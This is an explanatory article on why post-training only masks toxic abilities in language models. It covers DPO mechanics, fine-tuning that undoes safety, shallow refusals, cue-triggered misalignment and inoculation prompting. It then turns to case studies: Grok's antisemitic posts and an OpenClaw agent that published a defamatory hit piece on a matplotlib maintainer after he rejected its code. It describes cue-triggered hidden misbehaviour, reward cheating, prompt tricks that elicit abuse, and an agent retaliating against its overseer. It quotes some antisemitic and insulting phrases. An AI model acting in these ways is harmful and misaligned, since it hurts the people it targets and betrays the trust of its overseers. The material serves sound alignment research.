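The probabilities in this example are much larger than those of real replies, to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the reference model gives the sympathetic reply a probability of 0.02 and the insult 0.01. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the model gives the sympathetic reply 0.03 and the insult 0.001. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.1, and their logarithms are 0.41 and −2.30. Multiplying the difference between the logarithms by a β of 0.1 gives 0.27. σ(0.27) is 0.57, and the loss has fallen to 0.57.

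The loss depends only on how much the two ratios differ, which here is a factor of 15. It would be the same if the sympathetic reply had stayed at 0.02 and the insult had become 15 times less likely. Each pair's effect on the model also weakens during training. The effect is proportional to σ of the same difference with the sign reversed, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 after the changes above. This value approaches 0 once the model strongly favours the sympathetic reply, and training then hardly lowers the insult's probability any further.

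Rafailov and colleagues' derivation gives another reason why the insult doesn't disappear. The best possible model under the RLHF objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β),

where r is the reply's reward. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 makes the insult about 22,000 times less likely relative to the sympathetic reply. That is a large reduction, but any reply that the reference model could write keeps some probability. DPO aims at the same solution.

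Refusal training often uses a simpler loss. In one training example, a user might ask for cruel messages to send to a classmate, and the reply declines. The training program applies the usual penalty, −log p, to each token of the refusal. Making the refusal more likely makes other openings less likely, but the example contains no abusive reply, so it doesn't directly train the model to stop halfway through one. Developers can also use a refusal as the preferred reply in a DPO pair. Both methods train the model to respond better to a prompt, but neither tests whether it can still write a worse response.

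### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for what DPO changes in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two parts. Its key vector determines which internal activity switches it on, and its value vector is what it then adds to that activity. If x is the activity entering the layer, the layer adds

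Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors of neuron i, and f is a fixed function that is large when the key matches the activity and near 0 when it doesn't. Adding a value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely, so researchers can see which words the vector promotes by comparing it with the model's vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 labelled comments to tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones using GPT-2's internal activity. The probe was right 94% of the time. They then picked the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. Many of these promoted swear words or insults such as "idiots" and "losers".

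To test whether the vectors contributed to abuse, they subtracted each one from the model's final-layer activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. Subtracting one neuron's vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

For DPO, the researchers prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and paired its ordinary continuation with a toxic one, produced by pushing the model along the probe's direction. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

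Training barely changed the toxic value vectors. Across the whole model, each set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons became much less active, because tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to a consistent shift that moved the model's activity mostly outside the region where the toxic neurons switch on. Lee and colleagues concluded that the abilities learned from web text were "not removed, but rather bypassed".

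To check this, they made a small edit to the trained model, and its toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started, without any new training. This is strong evidence that the model had kept its ability to produce toxic text, since a small edit couldn't have rebuilt it from nothing. But GPT-2 Medium has only 355 million parameters. They also used the same probe to find toxic neurons and to produce toxic examples, so the study may have focused on open swearing and insults, which the probe detects best.

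### A change spread across the network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They agreed that DPO leaves the value vectors almost unchanged, but found that reduced activity in toxic neurons explains only a small part of its effect. They set a chosen group of neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and measured how much of the fall in toxicity this reproduced. They tested GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, using a different toxicity classifier, Detoxify.

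| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four broad groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the model's activity away from toxicity and the others moved it towards it, so the improvement was the net effect.

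The four groups in the last column contain every neuron that moved the activity away from toxicity. Some had value vectors pointing towards toxicity and became less active, while others had vectors pointing away from it and became more active. The groups also separate neurons by whether their activity was originally positive or negative, because a neuron with negative activity adds the reverse of its vector.

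Changing all four groups of neurons reproduced most of DPO's effect or exceeded it. This was partly expected, because Yang and colleagues had selected neurons whose changes reduced toxicity and left out those whose changes increased it. They also grouped the neurons as if toxicity had a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

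The revision changes the explanation of how DPO works but not the conclusion that harmful abilities survive it. Yang and colleagues describe these abilities as "thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions almost anywhere in the network could expose them.

The GPT-2 findings may not apply to every preference training method or model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Two methods made it easier to distinguish preferred from rejected replies using the model's internal activity. DPO and one other method made this harder in two of the three models, and the remaining two methods had little effect. The researchers used general preference data and started from models that had already had post-training, so their results are only limited evidence about toxicity.

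### How far toxicity falls, and how easily it returns

Post-training reduces the abuse that users see, whatever it changes inside the model. Zhang and colleagues found this in Mistral 7B as well as in the Llama model described earlier. Mistral's toxicity figure fell from 21.67% to 4.67% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 99.50% to 79.26% on toxic ones.

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) further fine-tuned several assistant models on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. Each model then continued 2,400 prompts, many chosen for severe toxicity. The table gives the share of outputs that a hate speech classifier scored above 0.5.

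| Model | Base | Assistant | Assistant after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |

In three of the four models, ordinary fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset undid most or all of the improvement from post-training. The models can hardly have learned to write abuse from Dolly, so they must have kept the ability from earlier training. Fine-tuning barely changed Llama 2 7B, but post-training had also helped it least.

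Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular versions that other people had modified. One version of Gemma 2 2B, altered to refuse less often, produced toxic text for 0.8% of prompts, about the same as the original assistant. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 7B did so for 10%. The Gemma result shows that a model can refuse less often without becoming more abusive, which suggests that refusing requests and writing civilly are partly separate behaviors.

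More recent models show a similar weakness when developers train them to reason step by step. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared assistant models with reasoning models made from them, using about 1,200 toxic prompts. With a neutral system prompt, average toxicity was 17.7% for the assistants, 41.9% for models fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and 31.4% for models trained with rewards for good reasoning. When the system prompt included an instruction to avoid toxic content, the assistants' average fell to 13.5%, but the average for models fine-tuned on worked reasoning fell only to 40.9%.

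Some of that increase may reflect general damage to the fine-tuned models, which also refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics and answered almost no questions about the news correctly. The reward-trained models are probably a better guide to what careful reasoning training does, and their toxicity rose less.

Assistants with no extra training can also give abusive replies to prompts designed to elicit them. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gave toxic replies to 34% to 40% of ToxiGen prompts. ToxiGen is a stress test, so these figures don't conflict with the low rates on harmless prompts.

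### Why refusals depend on their first words

Post-training may change only a small part of a reply, and refusals show this most clearly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base and assistant versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on 330 harmful requests. The Llama assistant began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The researchers also compared the two versions' predictions at each position in a harmful reply, and found a large difference for the first few tokens and a much smaller one after that.

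Making the base models start their replies with a refusal phrase cut the share of harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. The base models could already finish a refusal, so post-training only had to make them start one. But if a reply begins without a refusal phrase, an assistant is much more likely to continue it harmfully.

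Models have trouble recovering once they begin a harmful reply, partly because people rarely write training replies that begin to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning adds little practice, since a model that almost always starts with a refusal rarely has a harmful beginning to recover from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training on a token raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.99 for the first word of a refusal if the base model gives that word a probability of 0.01, but only 0.05 for a later word that already has a probability of 0.95 because the sentence has become predictable. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the refusal. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both supervised fine-tuning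 and DPO.

Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of later tokens. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability settled at around 0.5, which still leaves half of the maximum training signal. The explanation probably accounts for why early tokens change most, but not for why later tokens change so little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the training signal fades along the reply, so the model doesn't fully learn the later part.

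These experiments used requests for harmful help, but an insult can appear in the middle of a reply to a request the model would not refuse. Training that mainly affects a reply's opening would do little to prevent that, although preference training on tone might.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the model's internal activity. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that strengthening a single direction in that activity made models refuse harmless requests, while weakening it made them refuse fewer harmful ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found this too simple in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They measured directions for 11 sets of prompts that models tend to decline, including hate speech, criminal assistance and questions with missing information. Most pairs of directions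 had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were more than 50 degrees apart.

Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a shared core of features active in many kinds of refusal, and say more specialised features determine the style. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found groups of up to five independent directions that all controlled refusal.

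Post-training seems to connect a base model's existing ability to recognise harmful requests to a new habit of declining them. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons that best separated harmful from harmless requests. In post-trained models, changing the activity of these neurons affected whether the model refused. Base models had such neurons too, but changing their activity affected only the content of the text.

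The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that finding a few components responsible for some refusals doesn't show that safety as a whole is only an added filter. The experiments behind such findings cover selected models, and none show that post-training leaves everything else unchanged.

### Training that reaches further into the reply

Developers can train models to recover after starting a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal. This made the assistant's predictions differ from the base model's further into harmful replies and often improved its resistance to common attacks.

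*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of preference training on three models. Over a whole reply, it suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged form. Even standard DPO had some effect well past the opening, so calling it "only a few tokens deep" is an overstatement.

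In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment and then an explicit decision before it replies. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, but after the decision they gradually return to what they were before training. This makes the decision harder to bypass, though the model can still write the harmful text.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a signal already present in the model's internal activity, which distinguishes a harmful reply from a harmless one more clearly as the harmful reply gets longer. The signal is clearest if the software inserts, partway through the reply, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A developer can use this signal to stop a reply at any point, even when its text shows no sign of a refusal.

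### Models that pass standard tests but misbehave on cue

Post-training can also tie bad behaviour to particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only restrict when it appears. They trained models on bad data with one of several remedies, then asked them the eight standard questions used by Betley and colleagues, along with versions that resembled the bad data in some way.

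In the simplest experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes all contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But when one question was changed to mention a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When another asked how to make quick money "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned.

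The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python code. In one of two related experiments in the table, the model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. In the other, users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and the cue was a question framed as class material.

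| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then conversations | GPT-4o | about 0% | 0.41% |
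| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | about 0% | 7.1% |

The 90% mixture is the most worrying result. With no benign conversations in the training data, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions are misaligned. Making just a tenth of the data benign almost eliminated those answers, but a quarter of the answers with the coding cue were still misaligned. Anyone who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the model was safe. With the cue, the misbehaviour extended beyond code to the usual range of harmful advice, extreme views and deception.

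Training on helpful conversations afterwards worked far better than mixing them in. The remaining 0.41% is only about 10 of 2,400 answers, mostly to two of the eight questions. This suggests that the similar repair described earlier, which used a few hundred benign examples to correct the toxic persona, may be nearly complete, but it needs testing with cues before anyone relies on it.

The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code did no broad harm when users had asked for it. In GPT-4.1, the harm remained but depended on the educational setting. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

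Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by the two ways a model can reduce its loss on bad examples. It can change its behaviour everywhere, or learn to behave badly only where certain features are present. Benign examples penalise the first but not the second. The same explanation could apply to hostile web text, which is also a small part of a much larger, mostly harmless collection. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments used abusive training text.

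### Inoculation prompting

Developers use inoculation prompting to try to stop bad examples from changing a model's general character. During training, they add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then leave it out when people use the model. According to the persona account, a malicious reply to such an instruction is only weak evidence about the Assistant's own character.

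Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with that instruction. The inoculation suppressed misalignment on the standard questions without a system prompt. But some harmless system prompts brought it back, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". Misalignment was especially frequent with a prompt that told the model not to worry about offending people. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

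A second test mixed 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 used an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers trained ten other models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of these made the claim in at most 1% of replies. The researchers then excluded one model in which inoculation had failed and restored the training instruction for the other nine, which made the claim close to 100% of the time. Some models made it at a substantial rate even when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

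The models seem to have learned to respond more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning. But the result varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it could bring the character back.

Anthropic has had more success with inoculation prompting. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since begun using it to train Claude. The models in that study had learned to cheat on tasks to earn rewards, which is probably milder misbehaviour than imitating Hitler. They also learned from their own replies and reasoned before answering.

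Training on a model's own answers and including written reasoning both helped in smaller tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction. When tested with the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's false answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the effect of similar or opposite instructions. This method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3-32B. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to another model's answers reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

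The Anthropic study measured its 75% to 90% reduction without the training instruction, so that figure doesn't show what would happen if the model received a similar instruction in use. In the same study, ordinary safety training with RLHF on chat prompts eliminated misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

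## How system prompts restrain or release hostility

In the inoculation experiments, a few words in a system prompt could bring back behaviour that a model otherwise no longer showed. Companies rely on this sensitivity to system prompts to keep assistants polite, but it can also make them hostile. In July 2025, according to xAI, a few instructions meant to make its chatbot Grok more engaging led it to post antisemitic abuse in public.

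### Text placed before the conversation

A system prompt is ordinary text. When a user sends a message, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, a CNN report by Morrow and Eadicicco, includes an example from Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech. A user may ask only for cute puppy names, but the model receives a much longer text that begins by giving its name and describing it as helpful, concise and polite.

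In symbols, the model computes

P(next token | system prompt, conversation so far).

Changing the system prompt changes the model's input but none of its parameters, so it can't delete anything the model has learned. A new system prompt takes effect with the next reply, and its direct influence ends when the operator removes it.

Even a base model responds to a system prompt, because documents that open by describing a courteous expert usually continue courteously. Post-training strengthens this effect. Developers separate the system prompt from the user's messages with special markers and train the model on conversations in which the preferred reply follows the system prompt, including some in which the user asks for the opposite. The model learns to prioritize the operator's instructions, but only as a tendency. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said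 in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

### A courteous prompt against a hostile user

The odds calculation used earlier for training examples also works for prompts. Imagine that the model has to infer whether the assistant's lines belong to a hostile or a courteous speaker. All the numbers here are invented. The probability of a hostile speaker starts at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. A system prompt asking for courtesy divides the odds by 10, which brings the probability down to about 0.2%. The user is abusive, and each hostile turn doubles the odds. Ten turns multiply them by 2^10, or 1,024:

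(2/98) × (1/10) × 1,024 ≈ 2.09.

Odds of 2.09 to 1 are a probability of about 68%. The table compares this with three other cases.

| System prompt | Effect of each hostile turn on the odds | Start | After 5 turns | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | 2% | 40% | 95% |
| Courteous | × 2 | 0.2% | 6% | 68% |
| Courteous, but also asks the model to match the user's tone | × 4 | 0.2% | 68% | over 99.9% |
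| Courteous, and post-training has taught the model to stay calm | × 1.1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

With doubling, a little over three hostile turns cancel the courteous prompt, since 2^3.3 is about 10. The probability rises slowly at first and then steeply. Similarly, Riedl told CNN that added words in a prompt sometimes have very little effect and sometimes push the model "over a tipping point".

In the third row, the model becomes hostile in half as many turns because it uses the user's tone as a guide to its own. The last row shows what developers aim for. A user's insults are evidence about the user, so they should hardly change what a model expects of the assistant if it was trained on assistants who stay calm under abuse. Training doesn't always achieve this. ChatGPT, for example, has escalated in long arguments.

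A real model chooses among more than two speakers. Successive insults also carry much the same information, so the tenth should count for less than the first. We can use the calculation to explain why a prompt's influence can fade in a long conversation, but not to predict how many turns that takes.

### Assigning ChatGPT a character

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a system prompt could change a normally polite assistant, the version of GPT-3.5 that ran ChatGPT in March 2023. The system prompt told the model to speak exactly like one of 90 characters. These included politicians, dictators and journalists, as well as characters identified only by a description such as "a bad person".

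The researchers then gave the model two tasks. In the first, they asked it to say something about a country, religion, profession or other subject, mostly with requests such as "Say something bad about" it. They sampled five replies for each combination of character and subject, scored them for toxicity with Perspective API, and kept the highest score. In the second, the model completed each of 2,000 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* once. They also measured how often the model answered a request for toxic text instead of declining.

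| Character in the system prompt | Toxicity about a subject | Probability of answering a toxic request | Toxicity when completing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Journalists (average) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
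| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The "good person" control shows that giving the model a character doesn't by itself make it abusive; the character's reputation matters. But even playing "a normal person" made the model nearly three times as likely to answer a toxic request, with little change in toxicity. Perhaps post-training had taught the model to refuse mainly as the default assistant, so it refused less as any other character.

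For the historical figures, the increase depended heavily on what the user asked. Dictators scored 0.40 when the model answered questions about a subject and 0.16 when it completed sentences, compared with 0.09 for no character. Playing a dictator made the model much more likely to produce abuse on request, but only slightly more likely to add it to other text. Playing "a bad person" raised both scores sharply.

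Deshpande and colleagues summarise the effect as an increase of up to six times. Most of their requests invited a negative answer, and they used the worst of several replies, so the figure overstates how abusive a typical reply was. The model they tested is also long out of date.

Prompts that ask for politeness usually have smaller effects, partly because a polite assistant produces little abuse to begin with. The prompt "a good person" lowered ChatGPT's score by only 0.05, and the instruction that Kini and colleagues tested made only a modest difference to assistants. A written instruction worked much better on Li and colleagues' 4chan-trained base model, which had more abuse to suppress.

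### Grok before July 2025

Users of the social network X can tag Grok's account in a public thread. Grok then replies publicly, and its input includes other people's posts in the thread.

In May 2025, Grok began making false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. Before the cause was known, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial suspected a system prompt change and explained why in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*. He argued that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Text placed before every message would affect all the replies, which is what users saw.

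### The antisemitic posts and the instructions behind them

On 4 July 2025, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Two days later, xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

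xAI made a second change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. It updated code that prepares text for the Grok account on X, and the update restored a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

By then Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR describes a thread in which it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. It tagged an apparently unrelated account, pointed to the surname "Steinberg" and added "every damn time". When users asked what that meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. When asked which historical figure could best "deal with this problem", it named Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Other users got it to write graphic accounts of raping a named civil rights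 researcher.

That Tuesday, xAI stopped Grok's text replies, removed the "politically incorrect" line and said it would check for hate speech before Grok posted. On Wednesday, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This can only be part of the explanation, since Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok made some Nazi references nobody had asked for.

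xAI apologised late on Friday and gave a fuller account. Its engineers had run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones changed the result. They blamed three lines:

- The first told Grok "You tell it like it is" and that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to "reflect that in your response".
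- The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

These lines contain no instruction to be hateful, but according to xAI they led Grok to set aside its "core values" to keep users engaged, and to reinforce whatever leaning a thread already had, including hate speech. The instruction to follow the user's tone was especially harmful because it led Grok to prioritize earlier posts in the thread over responding responsibly. This matches the third row of the invented example, in which fewer hostile posts are enough to make the model hostile.

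Many early reports blamed the "politically incorrect" line in the published prompt, which is not one of the three instructions. The timing fits xAI's account, since that line had been there since Sunday and the problem peaked on Tuesday. But both sets of instructions were active at once, so timing alone can't show which was responsible. xAI evidently didn't regard the published line as the main cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt kept the line and added a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Another new instruction told Grok to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be trying to manipulate or provoke it.

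The episode then affected the replies of Grok 4, a newer model released that week. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as the answer. The hostile text came from a search result, not from the users. xAI changed the prompt again. In *15th July 2025*, Willison (2025) highlights a new line requiring that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok.

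### What the training data contributed

xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. As an account of what changed on 7 July, this is plausible. The behaviour appeared after an update to the instructions, and xAI traced it to particular lines. But it doesn't explain why an instruction to be blunt and engaging produced antisemitism and not just rudeness.

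In the odds calculation, a prompt multiplies the model's starting odds. If a model had learned nothing about antisemitic writing, those odds would be zero, and no prompt could raise them. "Every damn time" is an insinuation that only readers who know how antisemites use it will understand. None of xAI's three lines contained or explained the phrase, so Grok must have learned the pattern in training or picked it up from other posts.

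Riedl similarly argued to CNN that a model can talk about conspiracy theories only if its training text contained them. He mentioned forums like 4chan as a possible source and suggested that the new prompt had activated circuits the model seldom uses. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o makes his suggestion believable, though nobody has shown that Grok has a similar feature.

Jesse Glass, a researcher at the AI company Decide AI, went further and told CNN that Grok seemed to have been trained "disproportionately" on such material. The posts don't support that claim, because a model can learn to write abuse even when only a small share of its training documents are toxic, as GPT-2 did. Neither Glass nor Riedl had direct knowledge of how xAI trained Grok.

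X is a likely source of the hostile text. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, accepted that these posts could have become more hateful as X removed less content, but said it was hard to be sure without seeing the data. A gradual change in the data also couldn't explain a sudden change in Grok after one update.

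Messing also doubted the system prompt explanation and thought a change in training was more likely. He would expect a developer to prevent racist replies through post-training, or at least with a hate speech detector. If a single prompt was all that had kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He was speaking about the "politically incorrect" line, before xAI disclosed the other three. Those three were in use for 16 hours, which makes a change in training less likely. His point about post-training still holds, because a model with stronger post-training should have been able to receive those lines, and the extremist posts around them, without producing similar text.

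A CNN experiment a few days later suggests that the weakness went beyond the old instructions. CNN asked Grok 4, in a user prompt rather than a system prompt, to answer in a white nationalist tone. The model complied, and Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* quotes its warning about Jews as "the ultimate string-pullers". CNN repeated the test several times over several days, and by that Sunday Grok 4 no longer gave such answers. xAI didn't respond to CNN's request for comment, so the reason for the change is unknown.

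Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) rejects two simple explanations, that Grok was merely too eager to please and that it merely reflected a hateful internet. The two are largely compatible. Training supplied the antisemitic patterns, post-training failed to suppress them in this situation, and the instructions and threads triggered them. A fair test of how much each mattered would give several companies' models the same three lines of instructions and the same threads, then count the antisemitic replies.

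Such a test might have caught the problem before release. Experts who spoke to CNN suspected that xAI hadn't tested the update thoroughly. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), US legislators asked the company about its testing and its safeguards against hate speech.

### Abuse on request and abuse by copying

Grok later produced hostile posts without a faulty system prompt. In March 2026, users began asking it for "vulgar" remarks. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* reports that one reply repeated the false claim that Liverpool supporters caused the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. In another reply, Grok was asked to attack Manchester United and referred to the 1958 Munich air crash. Carroll (2026), in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on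 Hillsborough*, describes other posts Sky News found that contained profanities about Islam and Hinduism, and reports that British MPs questioned an X executive about Grok's posts.

Vulgar posts don't have to mock the dead, but here, as in the profanity experiment described earlier, contempt seems to have come with the coarse language. These users had asked for insults, though, so the posts show how readily Grok complied, not how it behaves by default. LBC reported that many of the posts had been deleted but that no one had announced a change to how Grok handles such requests.

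In August 2026, users found an even simpler method, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants...* (2026) describes. They put abusive text in their own profiles and asked Grok to repeat it. Grok posted a call for Musk's assassination and a baseless accusation against him.

Repeating abuse from the prompt is an exception to the rule that a prompt can trigger only what a model has learned. A model that can copy text can repeat a sentence it has never seen, so removing hostile text from the training data wouldn't prevent this. A system prompt could tell the model not to repeat abuse from profiles, but that would work only if the model recognised the text as abuse and gave the operator's instruction priority over the user's.

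### An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer

In these cases, Grok wrote short replies to people who were already talking to it. A persona prompt can matter more when a model works as an agent, with its own accounts and little supervision.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own through a person's computer. It was responding to a task labelled as a good first issue for newcomers (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to take part in every contribution.

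The agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh, using his full name. It had looked through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and it presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh reproduces parts of the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In them, the agent accused him of prejudice, said he was trying to "protect his little fiefdom" and attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple". The extracts contain no slurs or swearing, and much of the post reads like a complaint about discrimination. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent. The agent later apologised.

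OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session, much like a system prompt. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the SOUL.md that one agent's operator published anonymously in mid-February. The file included the line "You're important" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back when necessary, champion free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". It also encouraged swearing.

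The file also contained restraints, including "charm over cruelty" and an "only real rule" that began "Don't be an asshole". It had no elaborate role-play or coded text of the kind people use to get round a model's refusals and, as with Grok, no instruction to attack anyone.

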